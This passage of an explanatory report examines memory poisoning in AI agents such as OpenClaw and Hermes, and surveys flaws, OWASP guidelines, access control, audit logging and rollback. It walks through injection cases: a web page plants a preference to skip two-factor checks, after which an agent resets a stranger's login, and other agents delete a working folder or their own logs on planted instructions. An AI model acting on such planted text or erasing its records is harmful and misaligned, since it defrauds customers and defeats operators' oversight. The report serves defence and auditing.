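The maintainers accepted the argument after receiving reports of the flaw. They reversed the Telegram test, so the software now passes only if it blocks the message. They also supplied a repair command that looks up the account number behind each listed username and rewrites the operator's settings. Without this command, the stricter rule would have locked out legitimate users, and some operators might have refused the update.

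OpenClaw's connection to the phone service Twilio had an option to skip a check on incoming messages. The documentation called this option "less secure", which warned operators of a risk but didn't make clear that the option defeated the purpose of the check. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the option simply incorrect. The maintainers also removed this exception.

These reversals show that a project can change its decision about what is "intended". The exclusion for memory files might change in the same way, but it would be harder to replace because a permanent account number can establish who sent a message but not whether a remembered preference is true. The impersonation experiment also shows that checking account numbers has a limit. Even if a program compares them before it delivers a message, the model may still take a display name as evidence that it is talking to its owner.

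### One flaw in stored conversations

Another advisory, GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645, concerned stored conversations, which agents can use later. OpenClaw lets one agent session send a message to another. Language-model services expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw saved these messages as if the user had written them. As a result, they were indistinguishable from the user's own messages, both to the model and to the code that builds memories.

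An attacker who influenced one session, for example through a web page, could therefore send instructions to other sessions, which would save them as the user's own words. This is close to what happened at the hire firm, except that here the hostile text would pass from one session to another before it reached the memory.

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw by recording where each message came from. The new code labels each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the software itself, and it accepts no other labels, which makes a label harder to forge. When OpenClaw prepares a stored conversation for the model, it adds a short notice to any message that came from another session. The code that builds memories skips those messages.

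The patch shows that a working framework can record provenance without breaking compatibility with existing models. It would not have protected the hire firm, though, because the web page arrived within the employee's own session. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend labelling every piece of text that enters the context window, including skills and tool output. OpenClaw's later work on marking the origin of memories partly meets this recommendation.

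Nobody has counted how many operators installed this patch. SecurityScorecard estimated that more than a third of exposed deployments were vulnerable, which suggests that many were running old versions. Conversations that OpenClaw saved before the patch presumably carry no label, so an updated agent could still read an old message as the user's own.

### Flaws in other projects

OpenClaw attracts unusual attention, so its maintainers' record may not be typical. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) found 295 advisories in GitHub's database that were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned language models or related software. It identified 133 affected packages, including agent frameworks such as LangChain and two vector databases, Milvus and Weaviate.

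Most of the flaws were of familiar types. The largest group let attackers insert commands or code into a program's input. Another 22 involved unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds saved data in a way that can run code hidden inside it. Any library that saves and reloads an agent's state could have this flaw, and fixing it is clearly one of the maintainer's duties.

The researchers then classified a random sample of 100 advisories by the risks that OWASP lists for applications built on language models. Two people labelled each advisory independently, and an advisory could have several labels. Weaknesses in the component supply chain appeared in 44 advisories, excessive powers for the model in 20, prompt injection in 18, data and model poisoning in seven, and weaknesses in vector storage in one.

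The last two groups do not overlap, so at most eight of the 100 fall under the headings closest to agent memory. This count is only a rough indication, because OWASP's poisoning category also covers training data and four of the seven cases involved unsafe deserialisation. A flaw in a database used for memory may also appear under another heading, such as supply chain.

About four-fifths of the advisories had a fix when Shifat and colleagues collected them. Among packages for the programming language Go, 10 of 22 had none. So most maintainers repair the flaws they recognise, but operators can't count on a fix. Some unfixed advisories may have been recent, and the researchers left the question of how long maintainers take to fix flaws to a later study.

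An older study by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab examined 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages. Vulnerabilities often went unnoticed for more than three years, and over half had no fix when they became public. Language models did not cause these delays, which suggests that slow repair is a general problem of open-source maintenance.

Advisories are also awkward for operators to use. GitHub records the affected package, the severity and the type of coding error, but has no field to show that a language model was involved. The hire firm therefore could not search the database for flaws that let strangers write to an agent's memory. Its staff would have to read each advisory and work out whether the flaw was in a component that their agent used for memory.

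## Norms for memory hygiene and access control

Nobody has published an accepted list of precautions for agent memory. Such a list would spare the hire firm most of that reading, and customers, insurers and courts could use it to judge whether the firm or its agent's developers had been careful. The closest is a set of nine guidelines from OWASP, the software security non-profit.

### OWASP's nine guidelines

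In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten most serious security risks for AI agents. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, and a board that included members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it.

An earlier public draft of the entry, *ASI06 – Memory & Context Poisoning* (Beck, Habler and colleagues, 2025), advised developers to treat memory like a cache and empty it regularly. The published guideline on expiry covers only unverified memory, which is more realistic for agents that people use for their ability to remember.

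In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes all nine guidelines and compares them with Biotrackr, an agent Velida built to answer questions about personal health data.

| OWASP guideline | What Biotrackr does |
|---|---|
| Encrypt data and give each process the least access it needs | Does both |
| Scan new entries and the model's output before saving them | Saves them unscanned |
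| Keep users' sessions and subject areas apart | Separates conversations in the database, but not in a temporary cache |
| Admit only authenticated, curated sources, and keep sensitive data for less time | Authenticates its sources, but keeps conversations indefinitely |
| Record where entries came from and detect suspicious updates | Records the speaker, the time and the tools used, but raises no alerts |
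| Do not automatically return the agent's own output to trusted memory | Leaves out raw tool results, but reloads the agent's old answers when the user reopens a conversation |
| Test with attacks, keep snapshots and have people review high-risk actions | Lets the user delete a conversation, but has no attack tests or snapshots of conversations |
| Expire unverified memory | Expires cached results only |
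| Require two factors, such as a source score and a human check, before using high-impact memory | Trusts all messages equally |

Velida knows the entry well enough to write a guide to it, yet Biotrackr fully meets only the first guideline. Velida considers several of the gaps acceptable because the agent has a single user. Holding every hobbyist to the whole list would therefore be unreasonable. Expectations should depend on who uses the agent and what it can do.

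OWASP offers the list as voluntary guidance for "builders, defenders, and decision-makers", but does not specify in the nine guidelines which group should do what. It also sets no minimum requirements in them, so one auditor might accept a 90-day retention period for customer messages while another might insist on seven days.

A claimant could still use the guidelines as evidence, along with the cyber agencies' advice and threat catalogues such as PromptRiskDB's *Memory*, which lists manipulating a model's memory as a demonstrated technique. But it is easier to show that harm was foreseeable than that somebody broke a rule.

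In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories, including memory poisoning. OWASP's agent security project ranked first, with 65.3%. If that is a share of the maximum score of three points per threat, OWASP averaged about 1.96, just under the minimum of 2 that the researchers expected. They used generative AI to propose the threats and had a specialist review them, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution.

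### Proposals and advice from NIST

OWASP's list is not a NIST standard, although a NIST employee sat on OWASP's review board and NIST hosts a presentation of the list by Sotiropoulos, one of the list's leaders (*Agentic Security*, 2026). NIST's own work on agents consists mainly of proposals and voluntary advice, and none of it is a finished standard for agent memory.

The most formal of these projects is NIST's proposal to adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, to AI. NIST described the proposal in a concept paper and invited comments. The project page lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but the outline available for download covers predictive AI, so auditors have no finished set of agent controls to apply.

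In January 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that in February, NIST began an initiative to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity.

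On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agent incidents. The practices are final but voluntary, and according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover incidents during model training and evaluation. The agencies define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The hire firm's loss would therefore probably fall outside the definition. It might qualify if the agent had instead misunderstood an ordinary conversation and relaxed the two-factor check on its own.

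On 27 October, NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be treated as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. These principles apply directly to who may open a memory store. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all of them, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

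### What to do with a single note

OWASP's hygiene guidelines mostly describe actions that a program or a person can take on an individual memory entry. The hire firm's false note is a useful test case for each action.

The simplest measure is to restrict what the agent may save. A rule against notes that relax a security check would have blocked this note. But software that enforces the rule has to recognise rewordings, such as "regular customers use the short form", and it would also block the note on a test system where the note does no harm.

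Velida instead restricts what kind of material is saved. Biotrackr saves the user's messages, the agent's answers and the names of the tools it used, but never the tools' raw output. At the hire firm, this rule would have discarded the web page but kept the false note, because the agent wrote the note itself.

OWASP advises against returning an agent's own output to trusted memory because this can cause "bootstrap poisoning", a loop in which the agent's mistakes come back to it as trusted context. Agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes write most of their own notes, so a strict reading of this guideline would leave them with very little memory. A more workable reading is that such notes should stay outside trusted memory until they have been shown to be reliable.

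The software has to label each note with its source. If the firm's agent had kept the details that Biotrackr records, an employee could have seen that the agent used its browser just before it wrote the note, but not which page it had read. Storing the page's address as well would take almost no space. It would be more work to write the code that carries the address over whenever the agent rewrites or summarises the note.

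A program can also quarantine a doubtful note, which means storing it but keeping it out of the prompt. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends rejecting or quarantining entries that violate policy and sending suspicious ones to a person. Quarantine would have kept the false preference from influencing the later session. But it would also delay genuine notes, so the agent might keep using a builder's old delivery address. If nobody at the firm is responsible for checking the quarantine, quarantining a note has the same effect as deleting it.

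Expiry limits how long a false note can do harm. Velida suggests deleting conversations after 90 days, but the stranger exploited the false note after three weeks. A 14-day limit would have removed it in time. That limit would also have removed the preferences of any customer who hires tools once a month, and the stranger could have exploited the note sooner.

Velida also sketches a gradual form of expiry, which Biotrackr does not yet use. Each entry starts with a trust score T₀ between 0 and 1, which falls with its age t in days:

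T(t) = T₀ × e^(−0.01t).

The agent ignores entries that score below 0.5 unless a person has verified them. An entry that starts at 1 stays above that level for about 69 days, so the false note would still have scored 0.81 at 21 days.

For high-impact entries, Velida proposes a second rule, which requires a score of at least 0.7 and either verification by a person or an age of less than 24 hours. The false note would have failed this test after three weeks because nobody had verified it. But it would have passed on its first day, so a stranger who wrote in that afternoon could have got through. This gap could be closed by dropping the exception for new entries or by giving a low starting score to anything the agent derives from a web page, although the software could assign that score only if it had kept the label.

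Human review is the most direct check on whether a note is true, but it requires attention. If the agent saved 20 notes a day and an employee spent 15 seconds on each, the work would take a manageable five minutes a day. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. They also warn about simplified descriptions. The employee might approve "Update user preference" without a thought but stop at the full sentence about two-factor checks with a stranger's web address beside it. They recommend that the software reject any request that nobody answers in time.

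An agent's account of its own checks can mislead a reviewer too. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an agent that declares a supplier payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements. But a poisoned memory has influenced that verification, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

Someone who finds a false note still has to delete it. In Biotrackr, the user can delete only a whole conversation, which also removes everything useful in it. OpenClaw and Hermes keep their main notes in text files, so the hire firm could delete just the false line, though copies might survive elsewhere.

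### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

OWASP has also released free software, Agent Memory Guard, that implements part of ASI06. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (June 2026).

The operator sets the rules in a policy file, which can name entries that must never change, such as the user's identity number. To detect tampering, the guard calculates a hash of each of these entries, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, and compares it with the original. Other detectors check for phrases typical of prompt injection, passwords and personal data, changes to protected entries, and abnormally large entries. Depending on the policy, the guard then allows the entry, removes the sensitive part, quarantines it or blocks it. The sample policy that OWASP publishes with version 0.2.2 allows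 entries by default.

The project's own benchmark has 40 attacks and 15 harmless entries. The guard caught 37 attacks and flagged no harmless entries, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. It caught all the prompt injections and attempts to alter protected entries. Two of the three misses were access tokens slightly longer than the detector's patterns allowed, and the third was a large block of data just under the size limit. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, told Help Net Security that a second check, for sudden growth, would catch the large block in normal use.

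These results are good, but they come from a small, favorable test with attacks that the project's developers selected by hand. Fifteen harmless entries are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a guard that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless entries would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. In a GitHub discussion, *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the developer later claimed a 94.2% detection rate for version 0.3.0 on another benchmark, with machine learning turned on.

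The false note at the hire firm would probably have passed the detectors in the June version, because it is short and contains no password or phrase that looks like an attack. Storing the firm's real rule, that every reset needs a code, as an unchangeable entry would not have kept the note out. The agent added a preference beside the rule, without altering it, and later followed the preference. A hash can prove that an approved entry is intact but cannot detect that a new entry contradicts it.

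Gudur describes the current detectors as a first layer. Because the rules are public, an attacker can read them and encode a password so the patterns no longer match it. The hashes are harder to defeat, because knowing how they work does not help anyone change a fixed entry unnoticed. A participant in the GitHub discussion argued that agents also need a defence against memories that get past a scanner.

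Someone also has to connect the guard to the agent, and the hire firm would have needed a programmer to do this properly. A forum post, *Protecting LangChain agent memory from poisoning attacks*, offers the guard as a package that LangChain developers install themselves. With version 0.2.2, OWASP listed LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI as supported or planned frameworks, but not OpenClaw or Hermes. It planned protection for vector stores for a later release. An agent that can edit its notes file from the command line could also bypass the guard.

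### Who may read and write the store

Access control is meant to stop people and programs from going around such checks. OWASP's first guideline starts with encryption, which protects stored memories if someone steals the disk and memories in transit if someone intercepts them. Biotrackr's cloud provider encrypts the whole database by default, so Velida did not have to set this up. With OpenClaw and Hermes, the notes files are protected from theft only if the operator has encrypted the disk. Encryption would not have helped against the false note, because the agent could read it like any other.

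A database also needs to check who is connecting. Biotrackr's agent has its own identity, which can access one database account and nothing else, and it uses tokens that the cloud platform replaces automatically. Someone who took over the agent could not use that identity to reach Velida's other cloud resources, but the agent is allowed to change any conversation in its database account. This kind of least privilege therefore protects other systems more than it protects the memory itself.

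A stricter approach would let only one small component write to memory, and that component could not read web pages or install software. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by one of the leaders of the ASI06 entry, illustrates the risk with MemoryTrap, a flaw the author's team at Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a developer copied a code project, the agent offered to install missing packages, and the developer agreed. Hostile content in the project then reached the agent's memory and its settings for all projects, where it survived new sessions and restarts.

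The developer had approved an installation and unknowingly also accepted a change to the agent's memory. Strict permissions on the memory folder would probably not have prevented this, because software normally runs with the rights of the developer who installs it. The installer would have had to run under a separate account or in a sandbox, with no access to the memory.

Since version 2.1.50, Anthropic's Claude Code has kept users' memories out of the system prompt, so a poisoned entry no longer has the authority of standing instructions. The Cisco author considers this the right fix for the attack route they found. Hermes, by contrast, loads its notes into the system prompt.

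Passwords and access tokens should not be kept in memory. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less trusted agent during a handover. An attacker then only has to persuade the second agent to use it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* advises practitioners to keep credentials out of the text sent to the model's provider. At the hire firm, the agent would use a separate program to log in to the supplier's website without ever receiving the password. The employee would have to set that program up, which takes longer than telling the agent to remember a password. Agent Memory Guard can remove credentials from new entries, but the two tokens it missed show why it should only be a backup.

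### Why a shared gateway defeats separate memories

OWASP recommends separating users' sessions, and an operator might try to do this by giving each user a separate notes file. Suppose the hire firm does this for its ten employees but runs a single OpenClaw gateway. One employee's agent reads the hostile page and saves the false preference in that employee's file, so the other nine employees appear safe.

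But the gateway runs under one operating-system account, which must be able to open all ten files. The operating system cannot determine which employee the agent is working for. Unless the firm has turned on the sandbox, a manipulated agent with command-line access can copy the false preference into every file. Hostile text can also spread without any change to the notes, because such an agent can by default read the other agents' sessions.

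Moving the notes to a database does not solve the problem if the gateway logs in with one password for everyone, because every request then arrives under the same login. The database can enforce the boundary between users only if each user has a separate login or the gateway passes on an identity it has verified. OpenClaw's session keys do not meet that condition because they only route messages.

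Separation can also fail outside the main store. Biotrackr gives every conversation its own partition, a section of the database that other conversations' queries do not reach. But it keeps recent tool results in a cache, filed by type and date, so two sessions that ask about the same day receive the same copy. This sharing matters little when one person uses the agent, but on a service with many customers, false content could pass from one customer's session to another's. Velida proposes adding the session's identifier to each result's file name.

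Beck and colleagues describe how an outsider can discover such a leak. The attacker opens two accounts, notices that the answers in one reflect what they typed in the other, and then plants false information through ordinary conversation. An operator can test for the leak in the same way. An employee could tell the agent an invented fact from one account, such as a customer with an unusual name, and ask about it from another. A correct answer would show that the memories are not separate, but a wrong answer would be weaker evidence that they are, because the agent might have failed to save or retrieve the fact.

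OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate gateways for people who do not trust each other. With ten gateways, the hire firm would have ten installations to update, and when one employee was ill, no other employee's agent would have a record of what that employee's customers had asked for. Since its employees trust each other, the firm has little reason to accept these drawbacks. A company that hosts agents for competing businesses has a much better reason to separate them fully.

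### Defaults in four projects

Whether an ordinary operator has these protections depends largely on the default settings. The table groups the main documented controls of OpenClaw, Hermes and a paid Amazon memory service by who has to act. Its information on LangChain, which developers use to build their own agents, comes from the audit by Hossain and colleagues.

| Project and date | Built in | Optional | Left to the operator |
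|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, August and September 2026 | Local connections only, in an ordinary installation; pairing codes for unknown senders on most chat channels; an origin check before the background pass adds to the file of lasting facts | Sandbox; limits on reading other agents' sessions; a command that checks and repairs file permissions | Separate gateways for people who do not trust each other; review of the notes |
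| Hermes Agent, 2026 | Scan of new notes for known attack patterns; size limits on the notes files; isolation between sessions | Approval of new notes and skills | Reading the notes and removing false ones |
| LangChain, 2026 audit | None of the six protections in the audit | Policy checks before actions; limits on tools; monitoring | Any check on what enters long-term memory |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory, 2026 | Security of the underlying infrastructure | A gateway that limits users to their own entries | Separation by user and session; checks on new entries |

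Optional controls take very different amounts of work to put in place. An operator can turn on approval in Hermes with a setting, but only a developer can add a policy check to an agent built on LangChain. Some built-in controls are also more limited than they sound. For example, Hermes isolates sessions from one another but loads the same notes into all of them.

Microsoft 365 Copilot protects memory more by default than OpenClaw does. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI Memory* (2026), its memories are encrypted and follow the same security and compliance policies as the rest of a user's mailbox. Microsoft can do this because it supplies the assistant, the storage and the administrators' tools. OpenClaw's maintainers supply only the software and cannot assume that an operator has any compliance policies.

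The two ready-made agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, fall furthest short of OWASP's ninth guideline, under which an agent should rely on a high-impact memory only after a human check or similar proof. By default, neither makes a person approve every such memory. A hire firm that ran Hermes could have come close to meeting the guideline by turning on the approval setting, so it would bear some of the blame for leaving it off if somebody had told it the setting existed. A firm whose agent was built on LangChain would have had no such setting unless the agent's developer had written one.

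## Norms for audit logging and recovery

No setting stops every false note, so an operator will eventually have to find out why its agent did something harmful. On the day of the theft, an ordinary log at the hire firm would have shown an e-mail, a login reset and no errors. The cause was a web page the agent had read three weeks earlier, in another session.

### When a poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

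An investigator who sees only the later session may reasonably blame the language model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied this mistake with three agents that write reports together and share a vector database. They added documents that resembled company policies but called for reports to include customer or patient numbers, which real data protection rules would have kept out. Two safety classifiers, one of them trained to recognise memory poisoning, let all 70 documents through.

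The researchers then ran the logs of 64 harmful cases through three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure. One attributed every failure to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third gave ambiguous results for all 64. No method was right more than half the time. In their abstract, Ahad and colleagues mention only the method that always attributed the failure to the model, which makes the problem look more uniform than it was.

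According to one theorem, any log from an agent with a poisoned memory could also have come from an agent with a clean memory and a badly trained model. An auditor who studies only the model and its sessions cannot tell the two apart, so a company may keep retraining its model while the false entry stays in the memory store. This reasoning should not apply to a log that records where each memory came from, because only the poisoned agent's log would show that the hostile entry came from an outside source.

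### Finding the responsible entry by removing it

Ahad and colleagues propose changing the memory and watching whether the harm disappears:

1. Run the task several times with the full memory, and check that most runs cause the harm.
2. Sort the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved entry and repeat the runs. If the harm continues, put the entry back and remove the next one.
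4. Stop at the first entry whose removal ends the harm.

This method identified the responsible entry in 21 of 25 attack scenarios (84%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The researchers report an accuracy of 87.5% (21 of 24) because they excluded one attack scenario in which the harm did not recur when they repeated the task. In the other three failures, one model kept producing patient numbers without the false document because clinical text elsewhere in memory led it to do so. A forensic tool that inspects the content of entries identified the responsible entry in none of the 25 scenarios, since the documents read like genuine policy.

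The hire firm could repeat the fraudulent request in a test copy of its agent. With 20 notes and three runs per test, the search would take at most 63 runs. But the firm would need a copy of the memory from the day of the theft, and tools that did not reset real logins.

Removing one entry at a time would also fail if the agent had copied the false preference into a skill, because the remaining copy could still cause the harm. Checking every combination of 20 entries could take more than a million tests.

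*MemAudit* (2026) combines removal tests with a search for entries that fit poorly with the rest of the memory, then ranks the suspicious entries for deletion. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes measuring each retrieved memory's influence while the agent is running, instead of waiting until someone notices harm.

### What the log should record

A good log would narrow the search to a few entries before anyone ran such tests. It should show who or what wrote an entry, which source it came from, which step saved it, when the agent read it and which action followed. These sample records show what the hire firm would have needed:

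| No. | Time | Event | Who or what acted | Details | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 10:14 | Request | Employee | Summarise a page on account recovery | – |
| 2 | 2 March, 10:14 | Page read | Browser tool, for the employee | Page address; hash of the text; outside origin | 1 |
| 3 | 2 March, 10:15 | Memory write | Model proposed it; framework saved it | Note 17: "The user prefers to skip two-factor checks"; saved by direct command; outside origin; no approval | 1, 2 |
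| 4 | 23 March, 09:30 | Memory read | Framework, at session start | Note 17 loaded | 3 |
| 5 | 23 March, 09:41 | E-mail read | Mail tool | Reset request from an unverified sender; outside origin | – |
| 6 | 23 March, 09:42 | Action | Model proposed it; framework ran it | Login reset for customer 208; no code confirmed; no approval | 4, 5 |

An investigator could start at record 6 and follow the numbers back through records 4 and 3 to the web page. Searching forward from record 3 would find every other session that loaded note 17, so the firm could check whether other customers had lost accounts.

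*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that frameworks create a common audit record whenever they move content between the model's context, the conversation history, the memory and the outside world. Each record contains the time, the acting component, the person responsible, any approval, and the identifiers and trust labels of the content that went in and came out.

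Such links show what was in the model's context, not what caused it to act. Record 3 depends on both the employee's request and the page because the framework cannot determine which of them prompted the note. Dash and colleagues found that the model cannot reliably identify the source either. The cautious choice is to give the note the lower of the two sources' trust levels. But Shah and Kathrotia point out that one untrusted page can then make an entire summary untrusted, so they suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

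The framework's own code has to write these records, because a hostile page can contain a false statement of its origin. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call the framework had made fixed this. The framework also needs to record when memories are merged. In another study they cite, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on its source's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

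### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording software operations as timed units called spans, and it includes conventions for generative AI. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans record times, component roles and tool-call identifiers. The spans omit how far each source can be trusted, which user instructions a summary dropped, where merged memories came from and how often the agent has used an approval. At the hire firm, they could have shown the page visit and the later reset, but probably not how the note connected them.

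Shah and Kathrotia compared several kinds of log on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The faults included hostile text with a false source, a user instruction lost in compaction, and a merged memory that had gained authority.

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
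| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Proposed records, with fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Proposed records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between pieces of content, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing either of two other groups of fields lowered it less. These results are probably a best case, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal. They acknowledge that live agents need broader tests.

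Audit logging takes little time or storage. Writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of event, and a thousand records take up about half a megabyte. Checks that need a language model use more computing resources. A framework can send the records through OpenTelemetry as spans with extra fields, so operators who already use OpenTelemetry systems would not have to replace them.

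### Tracing an attack as a graph

An auditor still has to assemble the records into an explanation. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with a graph called Agent-BOM. Some nodes represent lasting parts of the agent, such as the model, its tools and its long-term memory, and others represent stages in a run, such as an input, a decision or an action. Arrows between nodes show, for example, that an action wrote to memory or that a later context read from it.

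An audit rule takes the form ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩. The audit starts at a suspicious node or arrow, v_entry, then follows the path back to its source (P_back) and forward to its effects (P_fwd). C is the set of conditions for a violation. For memory poisoning, C requires that the content came from an untrusted source and influenced later reasoning or action.

The researchers wrote a plugin for OpenClaw and reproduced four attack chains. In one, an attacker disguised an instruction to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it as a user preference and carried it out in a later session. The graph connected the deletion to the stored rule and to the attacker's original message. Li and colleagues report that their method reconstructed all four chains, but they give no error rates and describe no harmless runs, so the tests do not show how often the rules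 would flag a genuine note as malicious.

OpenClaw's ordinary logs did not contain all the data needed for the graph, so Li and colleagues had to add code at the points where OpenClaw assembles the prompt. They warn that the graph is incomplete if a framework does not report memory reads and writes. As with the memory zones, outsiders can add this code but have to maintain it.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning as well. Li and colleagues include it because it can help explain why an agent acted. In the tests by Ahad and colleagues, the false policy appeared in the agent's reasoning in 59 of 65 cases, which would have given an investigator a strong lead. In the other six, the agent followed the policy without mentioning it. Shah and Kathrotia also warn that a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. The reasoning can therefore provide leads,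 but the framework's records should be the main evidence.

### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weaker evidence if the agent or its operator can rewrite it. One of the live agents in the two-week experiment deleted its own records on an impostor's instructions, and a firm in a dispute with a customer might want to remove an embarrassing entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log that exposes such changes. Each record e_i contains a hash of the one before it:

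e_i.prev = H(e_{i−1}).

If somebody edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. The final record has no successor, so the software also combines each batch of records, for example 100, into a single hash M_t. It then links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1}).

The software publishes only R_t on a public blockchain, so the content of the records stays private.

The researchers tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed nine of each, missing only changes to the final record. Adding the batches exposed them all. Exposing a fork, in which an operator keeps two histories and shows different people different versions, required publishing the hashes. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network.

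The hire firm would seldom need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Publishing to a blockchain is most useful when parties distrust each other and have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. This might happen between the firm and a customer who lost an account.

These techniques cannot show that a log is complete. An action that bypasses the recorder is not logged, and an intruder who controls the machine can write false new records. Shah and Kathrotia add that the Agent Flight Recorder does not cover compaction or the merging of memories. The recorder could therefore keep its log intact but miss the step where a note lost the record of its source.

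### Restoring an earlier memory

Once the firm knows when the false note arrived, it could restore the memory from just before that moment. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system for this on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. Version v_j contains everything up to event t_j:

S(v_j) = snap(⟨e_1, …, e_{t_j}⟩).

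A rollback restores one snapshot and deletes all later versions. Rolling back to the version before a false note was saved therefore removes the note and every entry the agent later derived from it in that memory, including entries nobody knew about. It also deletes the genuine notes saved since then, and it does not remove copies stored outside the snapshot, such as a skill in a separate folder.

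Users can ask ChronoMem in ordinary language to undo a change. On two benchmarks, it chose exactly the right version in only 20.5% and 33.4% of cases, so an operator cleaning up after an attack should select the version from the log instead. Su and colleagues did not test the system on poisoned memories, but their results suggest that removing what an agent has learned works much better than telling the agent to ignore it. After a rollback, one small model's answers scored 36.1% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 2.3% when the model was only told to disregard later information.

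The firm should copy the current memory before rolling back, because the rollback will otherwise destroy both evidence and genuine notes. It could then restore the older snapshot and use the log to add back the later notes that do not depend on the hostile page. Someone would have to rewrite any summary that mixed the false preference with useful facts. Su and colleagues did not test this selective repair, and it would work only if the log recorded how the agent derived each entry.

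Existing products offer limited ways to undo changes to an agent's memory. According to Su and colleagues, Google's cloud memory service can restore an earlier version of a single entry, and the standard functions in Google's and OpenAI's agent kits can undo parts of a session. These features help if someone has altered one note, but they do not restore an agent's entire long-term memory.

Deleted text can also survive on the server that runs the model, which may keep intermediate calculations from earlier in a session. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases after a rollback. Clearing them fixed every case, so an operator that runs its own model should also clear them when it rolls back memory. No rollback can undo the login reset, so the firm would still have to lock the account and call the customer.

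### Who produces the log and who looks after it

The six cyber agencies ask developers to build logging in and operators to keep the logs. The same division suits memory, because the framework's code handles the page, writes the note and later reads it. The framework should log these events by default and store each entry's source with the entry. Ahad and colleagues tested another research system that kept its trust labels only during a session, and the labels were missing from the next session in 101 of 110 tests. A storage library's maintainer has to preserve the identifiers and labels that the framework supplies.

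The agencies advise denying the agent write access to the log. The operator should also deny it read access, because the log may hold a saved copy of a hostile page, which a search could bring back into the agent's context.

The operator also decides how long to keep the log. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the conversation that produced a memory for as long as the memory exists. If the hire firm had deleted its logs after 14 days, the record of the web page would have disappeared a week before the theft. An operator that wants to delete its logs sooner should therefore also expire its memories sooner.

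Nobody at a ten-person firm will read every record. A weekly search for notes from outside sources that the agent loaded before changing an account would produce a much shorter list, if the framework stores these details in separate fields. In a simulated investigation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant. Searching the right field returned only that record. Real investigators may do less well, because the researchers wrote both the incident and the queries.

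Shah and Kathrotia caution that finding the technical cause of a failure does not settle who is legally or organisationally responsible. The six sample records would show that the framework saved a stranger's claim without approval and that the firm left it in place for three weeks, but they would not show which failure was worse.

### Full logs and privacy

A log detailed enough to explain an agent's actions may contain customers' e-mails, addresses and unpaid bills. It is another target for thieves, and it creates more copies to find when a customer asks for their data to be erased.

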